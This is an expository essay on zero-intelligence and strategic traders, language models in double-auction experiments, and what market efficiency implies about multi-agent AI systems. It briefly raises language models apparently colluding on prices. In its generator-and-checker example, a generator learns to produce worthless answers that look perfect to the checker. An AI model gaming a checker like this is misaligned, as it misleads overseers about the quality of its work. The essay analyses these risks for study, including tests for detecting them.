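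The no-loss rule would prevent bubbles in this market, because traders who agreed on the asset's value could trade only at that value. Duffy and Ünver therefore replaced it with a true budget limit. Their traders can bid any amount up to their cash, and can sell as long as they own a unit. Each quote combines the average price in the previous period, p̄, with a random number u:

$$\text{quote}_t = \alpha\,\bar p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,u, \qquad u \sim U[0,\,\kappa F_t].$$

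F is the fundamental value, α is the weight on the previous price, and κ sets the top of the random range. The previous price starts at zero. The probability that a trader acts as a buyer falls over time from nearly 50 percent to about 25 percent. Duffy and Ünver call the traders near-zero-intelligence because they remember one number.

They chose the settings that best matched average prices and trading volumes in the human experiment. The weight α came out at about 0.85 and κ at about 4.08, so the random part of a quote averages a little over twice the fundamental value. If we leave out the declining tendency to buy, the average price follows approximately

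$$\bar p_t = 0.85\,\bar p_{t-1} + 0.15 \times 2.04\,F_t.$$

With the unrounded settings, this gives:

| Period | Fundamental value | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.60 | $1.12 |
| 4 | $3.24 | $3.35 |
| 8 | $2.76 | $4.61 |
| 11 | $2.40 | $4.81 |
| 15 | $1.92 | $4.53 |

The first price is 69 percent below the fundamental value, the same as in the full simulations. The tendency to sell makes the later bubble smaller in those simulations, where the price exceeds the fundamental value by at most about $1.30.

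The high shared range causes most of the overpricing, while the anchor makes prices rise gradually and slows their fall. If κ were 2, the random part would average exactly the fundamental value and, by the same approximation, prices would stay below the fundamental value until period 12 and exceed it by only 30 cents in the last period. When Duffy and Ünver removed the anchor, prices no longer started low and climbed. When they raised its weight to 0.95, prices rose so slowly that they didn't fall within 15 periods.

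Random errors cancel in this model, as they did in the market for rain contracts, but they cancel around a number that is too high. Duffy and Ünver chose the high range to fit the data, so the model doesn't explain why people would share it. It does show that a bubble doesn't require speculation, since its traders never buy in the hope of reselling at a profit. As Miller notes, this is supported by an experiment by Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Plott, in which bubbles formed even though people couldn't buy for resale.

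Some of the model's agreement with the experiment follows from the way Duffy and Ünver fitted it. Total trading over a session was 685 percent of the stock of assets in the simulations and 703 percent in the experiment, but they had fitted the model to the volume in each period. A better test is whether prices tend to rise after periods in which bids outnumber asks. In the simulations, they did. The relationship was about as strong in two of the three human sessions and reversed in the third.

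The model did less well when Duffy and Ünver applied the same settings to an experiment in which the fundamental value stayed constant. It produced bubbles in 95 of 100 simulated markets, while bubbles occurred in four of eight human sessions. Duffy and Ünver suggest that people may understand a constant value more easily and so behave less like random traders.

### When errors correct themselves

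In the simulations of the 1988 experiment, 34 percent of trades took place at bubble prices above the most the asset could still pay in dividends. These prices are incoherent in a strict sense, because no set of probabilities for the dividends can justify them. A buyer might still profit by reselling, but whoever held the asset to the end would lose money for certain. An outsider who could sell the market an identical asset and pay its dividends would make a guaranteed profit, like the dealer in rain contracts.

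Jamal and Sunder's heuristic traders and Duffy and Ünver's near-zero-intelligence traders both rely on anchors, but Jamal and Sunder's markets approach the Bayesian equilibrium while Duffy and Ünver's produce bubbles. In the $75 example, each adjustment moved the traders' estimate toward what the asset had paid, so a shared bias faded. The near-zero-intelligence traders adjust toward a range that is too high and carry the resulting price into the next period. Dividends add to their cash but never change their estimate of a reasonable price. Even when Duffy and Ünver gave the market no fixed end, the price settled at about twice the fundamental value and the bubble never burst.

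People seem to learn from experience in these markets. According to Miller, traders who have been through one bubble are more likely to avoid another, and those who have been through two rarely produce a third. Duffy and Ünver therefore offer their model only as a description of inexperienced traders. Their programs would start a second session with the same anchor of zero and the same high range, so the bubble would form again.

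## Markets with strategic programs and language models as traders

Random traders repeat their mistakes because they neither learn nor plan. More capable traders can do both, but they use these abilities to increase their own profits, and a choice that is profitable for one trader can prevent a trade. More capable traders therefore may not improve the market.

### The program that waited

In March 1990, the Santa Fe Institute began holding double-auction tournaments for computer programs, with $10,000 in prizes to be shared in proportion to the programs' profits. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared the 30 entries. A simple rule of thumb did significantly better than all the programs that predicted prices statistically, calculated an optimal quote or used learning algorithms.

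The economist Todd Kaplan's rule was to let others bargain and then take a good quote. Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, call such traders parasites because they accept other traders' quotes and never make their own. Parasites earn more than ZIP traders and more than belief-learning programs of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's design. According to Cliff, ZIP and Gjerstad-Dickhaut programs were the first two kinds to outperform human traders.

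A small example shows why waiting pays and what it costs. A buyer with value 10 meets a seller with cost 2, and each can either quote a price or wait for the other to do so. If both quote, they meet in the middle at 6 and gain 4 each. If only one quotes, that trader has to offer a better price to attract the other, so suppose the one who waited gains 5 and the one who quoted gains 3. If both wait, they don't trade. When a share w of all traders wait, the average gains are

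$$\text{quoting: } 4(1-w) + 3w = 4 - w, \qquad \text{waiting: } 5(1-w).$$

When hardly anyone waits, waiting earns nearly 5 and quoting nearly 4. Traders who switch to the more profitable strategy will therefore start to wait, until the share who wait, w, reaches 1/4 and both strategies earn 3.75. One pair in 16 then fails to trade, so efficiency is 94 percent. Everyone also earns less than the 4 they would have made if nobody had waited.

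The Santa Fe entries were varied enough that waiting did little harm. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that prices in the mixed markets typically converged to equilibrium and that efficiency was nearly 100 percent. But if every trader waits, nobody trades. Posada and López-Paredes therefore let traders choose among the three strategies. Prices always converged to equilibrium when traders relied on their own past results, but the market was less efficient when they imitated others who had done well. This fits the example, since a strategy that is profitable when few traders use it stops being profitable once everyone copies it.

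### Traders who evolve their strategies

Chen and Tai (2003), in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency in Double Auction Markets*, asked whether smarter traders make a market less efficient. They randomly generated 20 markets, each with four buyers and four sellers who could trade up to four units. Every trader had 50 small programs and used one, picked at random, in each trading period. After every 100 periods, the software used genetic programming to create a new set for each trader by copying, combining and mutating the programs that had earned the most. The experiment ran for 100 generations.

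Chen and Tai ran every market in two versions. In one, a quote limit held traders to the no-loss rule. In the other, they could quote any price, and Chen and Tai call these traders "smart" because they could develop more strategies. Efficiency, averaged over the 20 markets, was:

| Version | First generation | Last generation | Range in last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the quote limit | 43.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% to 98.8% |
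| Without it | 26.1% | 88.8% | 79.3% to 98.3% |

The limit led to higher final efficiency in 19 of the 20 markets. It works differently here than among ZI-C traders because the trade price is halfway between the bid and the ask. A buyer can therefore bid more than a unit is worth and still pay less than its worth.

Suppose a seller with cost 0 asks exactly 0, one buyer has value 9, and another has value 5. The first buyer bids at random between 5 and 9. The second buyer can't win with the limit, but without it can bid up to 10 and still not make a loss, since the price is half the bid. If the second buyer bids at random between 5 and 10, it wins 60 percent of the time. Chen and Tai use the same numbers but give 20 percent, which counts only the bids above 9 that are certain to win. When the second buyer wins, the surplus is 5 instead of 9, so expected efficiency falls to 73 percent.

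Nobody loses money in this example, with or without the limit. The limit raises efficiency because it ensures that high bids still indicate high values, as it does among ZI-C traders. But when traders can exploit the pricing rule, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient.

Chen and Tai conclude that smarter traders reduce efficiency, but their figures support a narrower claim. Their "smart" traders had more freedom but learned in the same way, and efficiency rose greatly in both versions as the traders learned. Chen and Tai point out that traders who just quoted their own values and costs would reach 100 percent efficiency, so high efficiency is not good evidence of intelligence. They did not run ZI-C traders in these markets, so it is unknown how much of the 96.3 percent the rules would have produced by themselves.

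The markets without the limit never stabilized. When a low-value buyer bids aggressively, the high-value buyer has to bid more. Once the low-value buyer gives up, the high-value buyer can save money by bidding less, which lets the low-value buyer compete again. Cliff found a similar pattern when he let simple traders keep adjusting a single setting to whatever had been most profitable. Their strategies stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions and then changed.

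### Language models in Smith's auction

Large language models can trade by following written instructions. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested three of them in the first market that Smith described in 1962, which had 11 buyers, 11 sellers and an equilibrium price of $2.00. Each round lasted 300 turns. In each turn, the software picked a trader at random. That trader could see all earlier quotes and trades, and could accept the best standing quote, improve on the best quote on its own side, or pass. The instructions forbade loss-making trades, but the software did not block them.

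Each market consisted of copies of one model and ran for five rounds. Over ten runs, average efficiency was:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, improved steadily. Its convergence coefficient, which measures how far prices are from equilibrium, fell from 27.6 to 11.7 percent, still above the 3.5 percent reached in the last period of Smith's experiment. Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design their experiment to test the effect of model size.

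They give no efficiency figures for Smith's traders, but efficiency in the fifth and last period can be worked out. Only one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller traded in the whole experiment, once each. Both must have traded in the fourth period, which had seven trades, because each side had only six intramarginal traders. The six trades in the fifth period were therefore between the six intramarginal buyers and the six intramarginal sellers, so efficiency was 100 percent.

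The models lost surplus mainly by holding out for better prices. Most of their improved quotes beat the previous one by one cent. GPT-5.4 usually traded only when the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept a quote when the gap was still about 50 cents. In 300 turns, one-cent steps can close gaps of at most $3 in total, or 50 cents for each of six trades, and GPT-5.4 made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. The models were told that a cap on orders could end the round but not what the cap was, so they may have held out partly because they didn't know how much time was left.

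Improving the best quote one cent at a time can be a sensible strategy for an individual trader. Shaver, one of the simple programs Cliff describes, always improves the best quote by the smallest permitted amount, and in some trials it has beaten programs that use machine learning. Like waiting, this strategy works well when other traders are less patient. In the market of GPT-5.4 traders, they traded only with each other, so none of them had a less patient trader to trade with.

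Struski and colleagues compared the models with people but not with ZI-C traders, so the share of the efficiency due to the auction's rules is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that random traders would have had enough time to trade. The intramarginal pair with the least to gain is a buyer with value $2.25 and a seller with cost $1.75. Each trader gets about 14 of the 300 turns. If the highest permitted price is $4 and the best bid and best ask stay in force, two ZI-C traders with this value and cost and 14 quotes each would trade with each other about 85 percent of the time. This ignores displacement by other traders, so it does not predict the efficiency of the whole market. But it does suggest that the models could have done worse than random traders, which makes the lack of that comparison more serious.

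The slow approach to equilibrium also makes collusion harder to detect. Other researchers have taken high prices and repeated one-cent cuts as signs that language models are colluding. Struski and colleagues object that their own traders produced similar patterns in markets where prices failed to converge. Collusion affects efficiency only if it prevents trades or changes who trades. In the six-trader example, if the sellers with costs 2 and 5 agree to charge 7.90, the buyers with values 10 and 8 still buy, and the surplus is still 11. If they agree on 8.50, only the buyer with value 10 buys, and the surplus is at most 8.

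### The same models under different rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders and changed the market. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the largest possible surplus was 120. He used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran ten markets of five periods for each model under each of five sets of rules:

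- In the call market, all traders submit sealed quotes, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In the continuous double auction, traders arrive in random order and get one turn each.
- In the posted-offer market, sellers name fixed prices and buyers choose among them.
- In the posted-bid market, buyers name the prices and sellers choose.
- In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers with sellers at random, and the two sides make one proposal each.

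| Rules | Average efficiency | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 35.2% | 89.1% |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 51.1% | 85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The rules affect these traders, but not all in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash realized the full surplus in the call market but only 35.2 percent in the continuous double auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 81.4 percent. The rules also affected who profited, with buyers receiving 83.7 percent of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 percent when buyers did. The models that posted prices evidently gave away too much of the surplus, unlike in Struski and colleagues' auction, where they were too stubborn.

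Chupilkin did not run random traders either, but two baselines are easy to calculate for bilateral bargaining. If the highest permitted price is 100, ZI-C traders realize about 18 percent of the possible surplus. Traders who quote their value or cost make every profitable trade that the random pairing allows and realize 84 percent. The language models averaged 56.4 percent, between the two baselines. In the call market, traders who quote their value or cost would realize 100 percent, so Gemini's perfect score there required no skill.

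The experimenter imposed the no-loss rule here too. Chupilkin's software moved any loss-making quote to the trader's own value or cost. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a one-round auction for language models in which bids above value are invalid. Under such rules, a model's efficiency is weak evidence of whether it would avoid losses unaided.

### Asset markets and missing baselines

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which each language model receives a role, such as value investor, speculator or market maker. The software collects all the orders in a round before it clears the market. In one scenario, a share pays an average dividend of $1.40 per round and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its fundamental value is $1.40/0.05, or $28. Trading starts at $56 in that scenario and at half the fundamental value in another.

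The models followed their roles consistently, even when this lost them money, and Lopez-Lira remarks that they do not care about money unless instructed to. Depending on the mix of roles, prices moved toward the fundamental value, formed bubbles or reacted too slowly. One mix included two traders whose instructions made them optimistic. A bubble in such a market may come from the instructions, just as Duffy and Ünver's bubbles came from the high range they gave their traders. Lopez-Lira compares different mixes of roles but does not test random traders in the same market, so the contribution of the market's rules is unknown.

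Two other experiments do include random traders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) mixes Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with noise traders, who buy and sell random quantities. A market maker quotes buy and sell prices 0.5 percent apart. The larger the share of language models, the more closely the price follows the asset's fundamental value. This is good evidence that the models improve price accuracy, but the noise traders ignore value, which makes them a weaker baseline than ZI-C traders. The improvement also depends on the models having accurate information, since an error they all shared would distort the price.

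Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, had households trade electricity in repeated double auctions. In the early rounds, bidding by a language model led to more trade than random bidding or bidding by a learning program that mostly repeats whichever price has worked best so far. However, more trade does not always mean more surplus.

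Tests of individual traders' performance do not measure the total gains from trade, which could be the same whoever gets the better deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports one such test, in which nine language models with up to 72 billion parameters faced specialized negotiating programs. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none.

*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), which proposes to forecast markets with large numbers of neural-network traders, calls the zero-intelligence result "a direct, unresolved objection" to its own core premise. If random traders produce the same efficiency, high efficiency is no evidence that more elaborate traders are realistic. The paper suggests looking at features of real markets that zero-intelligence models do not reproduce, such as the clustering of turbulent periods.

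### Whether random traders set a floor

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from Gode and Sunder that "market structure, not trader sophistication, does most of the work", and argues that rules matter even more when the traders are opaque software. Chupilkin's results support the claim that rules matter, but the score of random traders does not predict how well capable traders will do under the same rules. In Smith's market, final efficiency was 67 percent with GPT-5.4, 91 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and 100 percent with people, so no single ZI-C figure could have predicted all three.

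Nor is that score a minimum that capable traders are sure to exceed. Suppose a seller with cost 0 faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and who accepts any price up to that value. A seller who names one price p and sticks to it earns an average of p(1 − p/10), which is highest at a price of 5. The buyer then accepts half the time, and efficiency is 75 percent. A ZI-C seller instead draws a new ask between 0 and 10 each time the buyer refuses. With k asks, expected efficiency is

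$$1-\frac{2}{(k+1)(k+2)},$$

which is 67 percent for one ask, 83 percent for two and 95 percent for five. The strategic seller is therefore better for the market when there is time for only one quote, and worse when there is time for more. Compared with a random seller who gets five asks, the strategic seller earns only 0.12 more on average, but the total surplus falls by about 1.01.

This fits the experiments with language models. In bilateral bargaining with one proposal each, the models did far better than random traders would, but in Smith's auction with 300 turns, their refusal to compromise left many profitable trades unmade. Random traders eventually draw a quote close to their limit, so they never refuse to compromise for long.

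Efficiency also need not rise steadily as more traders become strategic. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, studied a two-person double auction in which strategic traders can reach full efficiency in equilibrium. If some traders are naive and quote their own value or cost, no equilibrium is fully efficient. This is probably because a buyer who may be facing a naive seller is tempted to bid less, and the lower bid fails if the seller is strategic. Two naive traders would make every profitable trade, so full efficiency is possible when all traders are naive or all are strategic, but not when the two kinds mix.

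## What the result supports about AI systems built of parts

Traders who quote at random ignore total surplus, yet a market made of them can look as if it maximizes that surplus. By analogy, an AI system made of several parts might look like a coherent optimizer even though none of its parts is one. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. They compare these agents to people in financial markets, whose separate decisions combine through prices and can achieve more than any one participant could.

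The analogy holds as a claim about what is possible. A market where ZI-C traders exchange one good for money comes close to maximizing a fixed quantity, and an AI system built the same way would too. But many AI systems that resemble this market work differently.

### A generator and a checker

Suppose one part of a system, the generator, proposes n answers to a question, and another part, the checker, keeps the best one. The quality of each answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best answer has a quality below t only if all n answers do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The expected quality of the best answer is therefore

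$$\int_0^1 (1-t^n)\,dt = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose one part of an AI system generates answers whose quality is independently and uniformly random between 0 and 1, and another part selects the best one. The expected quality of the selected answer is 0.5 for one generated answer, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine. Someone who saw only the selected answers would conclude that the system aims for good answers and usually finds them.

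The generator is as likely to propose an answer of quality 0.1 as one of quality 0.9, so it has no preference among them. But the checker ranks every answer and always picks the highest-ranked one available, as a coherent chooser would, so one part of the system is already coherent. If we reverse only the checker's ranking, the expected quality with nine answers drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

No part of the six-trader market contains such a ranking. The buyer with value 8 has only its own value to work with, and the auction compares quotes without any information about what a unit is worth to each trader. Only the experimenter adds up the surplus. If we raise the third buyer's value from 4 to 11, the two units will tend to go to the buyers with values 11 and 10 instead of 10 and 8, even though the auction's rules haven't changed.

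An AI system could also spread its values over its parts. Suppose a computer can run only one of two programs next, and program A is worth 1 to the users while program B is worth 0.5. Each program bids a random amount up to its own worth, and a scheduler runs the highest bidder. A wins 75 percent of the time, so the average worth is 0.875, compared with 0.75 if the scheduler picked at random. Neither program has any information about the other, and the scheduler receives only the bids. The system does somewhat better than chance at a goal that none of its parts represents, so it supports the analogy in a way that the generator and checker do not.

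### What has to carry over from the market

ZI-C markets are efficient because each trader has a value for the good, a filter blocks losing trades, traders can quote repeatedly, and the auction favors better quotes. An AI system needs a counterpart to each of these for the result to apply to it.

The values also have to be right. In the example with two programs, somebody has to set program B's value at 0.5. If that value is overestimated and B bids up to 2, it wins 75 percent of the time, and the winner's average worth falls to 0.625, lower than if the scheduler picked at random. Gode and Sunder avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves. In an AI system, working out how much each part can contribute may take most of the intelligence that the bidding seemed to make unnecessary.

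The filter has to detect losses. Engineers can put it in an agent or in the software around it, regardless of which part of a market should get credit for the no-loss rule. But ordinary safeguards don't check for losses. A spending limit, for example, blocks payments that an agent can't afford, but it allows purchases that are worth less than they cost.

Repeated attempts help less when they share errors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the members of an AI collective may be copies of a single model, which would make them easy to coordinate. Suppose the generator consists of nine copies that all give the same answer half of the time and answer independently otherwise. The expected quality is then 0.7, instead of the 0.9 expected if they always answered independently. The paper also lists diversity as one of the two main sources of collective intelligence in human organizations, along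 with working in parallel.

A system also gets fewer chances when its actions can't be undone. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 35 percent of the time. With three independent tries per step and a checker that recognizes success, this rises to 99 percent. But an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file may not get another try. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) consider combining several attempts impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the state of the world usually can't be reset.

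A rule that favors better proposals needs a sign of quality that is hard to fake. In the auction, this sign is a binding bid, because a buyer who bids more than the unit is worth can lose money. A language model faces no penalty for describing a wrong answer as certain, so a system that favors confident answers may favor wrong ones.

### Inferring the objective

Gode and Sunder could measure efficiency because they knew the largest possible surplus. Someone who observes an AI system usually has to infer from its behavior what it is maximizing, and often doesn't know the highest achievable score.

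Suppose a checker always keeps the longest of nine answers, and the longest answer is also the most accurate one for 80 percent of questions. A random pick would be the most accurate one only 11 percent of the time. An observer who assumes the system aims for accuracy will see a good optimizer that makes occasional mistakes, while one who assumes it aims for length will see a perfect optimizer. More data of the same kind can't show which observer is right.

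An observer who is free to choose any objective after seeing a system's behavior can always find one that fits. For example, any system perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. An attributed objective is therefore informative only if it predicts what the system will do under new conditions.

### Five tests

An observer can create such conditions by changing the system or its surroundings. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that social scientists can legitimately explain why a pattern of behavior is robust, even if they don't explain how it arose. The tests below are meant to find this kind of explanation. They involve randomizing a part, removing the filter, changing the connecting rules, shifting the environment and improving one part.

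Suppose that each of the system's nine answers is a setting on a dial from 0 to 1, so that the answers can be averaged, and that each answer's quality equals its setting.

| Change | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| The checker picks an answer at random | 0.50 |
| The system has no checker and returns the first answer | 0.50 |
| The system averages the nine answers | 0.50 |
| The checker has always kept the longest answer, and length stops tracking quality | 0.50 |
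| The generator's answers range from 0.5 to 1 | 0.95 |
| One answer in ten is worthless but looks perfect to the checker | 0.35 |

Four different changes lower the quality to 0.5, so a drop in performance does not by itself show where the order came from.

An experimenter can test a part by replacing it with one that acts at random, as Gode and Sunder did with all their traders at once. If the system does as well as before, the part's intelligence was not needed for the result in that environment. If it does worse, the part contributed something, but not necessarily the objective. For example, replacing a skilled generator with a random one lowers the quality of the answers without changing which answers the system prefers. If Gode and Sunder had replaced only one of their twelve students, the other eleven might have made up for it, and high efficiency would have shown little about whether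 the market needed intelligent traders.

One way to test whether a system's parts avoid losses by themselves is to remove the filter that prevents losses. Efficiency in the 1993 markets was much lower without the no-loss rule, and a drop like this shows that the parts relied on the filter. If performance holds up, the parts may still be careless, because the environment may offer few ways to lose, as in a market without extramarginal traders. The test therefore needs an environment where careless parts would do damage. For example, running Chupilkin's markets again without automatically correcting loss-making quotes would show how often language models avoid losses unaided.

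One way to test whether a system pursues an objective is to change the rules that connect its parts. A system that pursues an objective should work around a new obstacle if it can, whereas order that comes from the rules should change with them. For example, efficiency fell sharply in Gode and Sunder's market when it rejected bids above a low price ceiling, because ZI-C traders didn't adapt. Human buyers could have learned to bid just below the ceiling. But a system that pursues its objective incompetently can also fail this test, so failure is more informative when the workaround is easy.

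Changing the environment can distinguish objectives that usually lead to the same choices. If the observer supplies questions whose longest answers are often wrong, a checker that keeps the longest answer will start to choose badly, while one that ranks by accuracy will not. Changing the environment can also reveal the limits of an apparent objective. Miller's random traders did well in a market with one season but worse once buyers had to choose when to buy. They had seemed to maximize surplus only because the simpler market did not require them to plan.

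If all the parts of a system serve one objective, improving one of them should help or make no difference. Raising the generator's average from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the system's expected quality only from 0.90 to 0.95, because the checker was already discarding most of the bad answers. A small gain for the system therefore doesn't mean that the part improved only slightly. A loss is more informative, because it suggests that the parts have different objectives. A seller who learns to name the most profitable price can reduce the total surplus, because the seller's objective is profit. A generator that gets better at satisfying the checker may learn to produce worthless answers that look perfect. If one answer in ten is of this kind, generating more answers eventually lowers the expected quality, which is 0.45 with one answer, 0.55 with three and 0.35 with nine.

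### Incoherence in capable models

A single language model can also fail to behave like a coherent optimizer. Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

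The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error due to variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

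Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

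This is a reason not to assume that a more capable system is a more coherent one. But all the language models date from 2025, and the share due to variance can rise even as a system improves in every respect. The system with a generator and a checker shows how. If a perfect answer has quality 1, its errors are:

| Answers | Connecting rule | Expected quality | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
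|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.333 | 25% |
| 9 | Keep the best | 0.90 | 0.018 | 45% |
| 9 | Take the average | 0.50 | 0.259 | 4% |

Keeping the best answer reduces bias more than it reduces variance, so error-incoherence rises. Averaging makes the system very consistent but doesn't make its answers any better on average.

Hägele and colleagues found the same effect of averaging in a real model. They collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged its answer probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Since the model did not change, the added consistency came entirely from the rule for combining its responses.

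Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the sense of having no utility function. A chooser with circular preferences is open to a money pump, but its error-incoherence is zero if it makes the same choices in every trial. A chooser who is indifferent between two answers can choose between them at random and still be coherent in the utility sense.

### General capability from groups of agents

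Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a patchwork AGI with a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyze trends. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and combines the results. They suggest identifying a patchwork AGI by looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

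That is a test of capability and gives little evidence about coherence. In the example, the orchestrator holds the goal of writing a report, much as the checker holds the ranking of answers. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might also emerge without an orchestrator, for instance in markets where agents buy skills from one another, but they do not test this. Such a system would be closer to Gode and Sunder's market.

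*Institutional AI* (2026) cites an information-theoretic analysis in which groups of agents performed well when their members shared objectives and made complementary contributions. ZI-C traders share no objective, but the two results are compatible, because an auction doesn't need shared objectives when its rules turn each trader's limit into a useful signal. A group that writes a report has no such rules unless somebody designs them.

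*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes deliberately building AI systems of this kind from agents with limited abilities, information and permissions, so that people can check each agent against a narrow specification. The paper acknowledges that a group of agents may be harder to predict than a single model, and that an orchestrator with unlimited access would bring back the risks of a single powerful system.

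Random traders give this proposal some support, since they show that very limited parts can achieve a great deal together. But they also show a limit to checking the parts one by one. Someone who inspected each ZI-C trader would find one number and a random number generator, but nothing about total surplus, and would also have to study how the auction ranks quotes. Hyland and colleagues call for monitoring the whole system and the messages between agents, which suits this need better than checking individual agents.

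### Crediting the whole or its structure

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organized group, such as a company, can be an agent with its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from those of its members. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to groups of AI agents, as does *From AGI to ASI*.

A standard kind of example shows how a group's judgments can differ from its members'. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to release a program, and they agree to release it only if it is both safe and useful:

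| | Safe? | Useful? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments contradict each other. The group can avoid this by voting only on safety and usefulness and deriving the decision from the results. It then releases the program, although two of its three members oppose the release. To be consistent, the group has to adopt a judgment that most of its members reject.

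By this standard, a company can be an agent, but a market of ZI-C traders is not, because nothing in the market compares allocations or corrects conflicts between its choices in different periods.

Daniel Dennett set a more permissive standard. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them. In an ordinary double auction, someone who assumes that the market "wants" surplus will predict fairly well who gets the units. But under Gode and Sunder's low price ceiling, the same person would expect the buyer with the higher value to get the unit, which usually doesn't happen. Because the assumption works only in some environments, the market has at most a limited form of agency by Dennett's standard.

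Others think the order comes from the structure around the individuals. In *Economic Reason* (1996), the philosopher Andy Clark describes human reason as a series of quick adaptive responses that depend closely on external structures. He thinks individuals can become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine" where institutions are strong and have survived competition. *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions* (Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca, 2019) connects that phrase with zero-intelligence traders. Dekker and Remic attribute to Friedrich Hayek the similar view that rationality emerges from people's interactions within institutions.

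Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made a related argument in 1994 about the theory of rational choice, which explains behavior by people's preferences and beliefs. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they held that the theory works best where people have little choice. Firms that don't make a profit go out of business, so economists can predict that the surviving firms will act as if they maximize profit, whatever their managers want. It is risky to treat such predictions as descriptions of how people think, and the same caution applies to AI. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect score in Chupilkin's call market was a poor guide to how it would trade under other rules.

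Gallagher and colleagues object that Clark's account gives the participants too small a role. Markets constrain people but also let them do new things, such as changing a price to find out how competitors will react. The Santa Fe tournament supports this objection, because its rules allowed Todd Kaplan's program to profit by waiting but did not require waiting. Market structure explains the most when participants do little with the freedom it leaves them, so it explains the results of random traders best.

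The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that can describe both a whole and its parts as agents. He expects the first AGI to be a composite in roughly the way a human mind is. The whole need not be more powerful than its parts. His example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. A critic replied that the components of such an AI will not be much like agents, and that describing a mind as a group of agents is not very useful.

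The example of the generator and checker supports the critic's view, because calling the generator an agent adds nothing to the explanation. The example of a company supports Kulveit's view, because predicting what a company will do requires knowing both its goals and those of its employees. Random traders fit neither view well, since the order in their market comes from values and rules that belong to no single agent.

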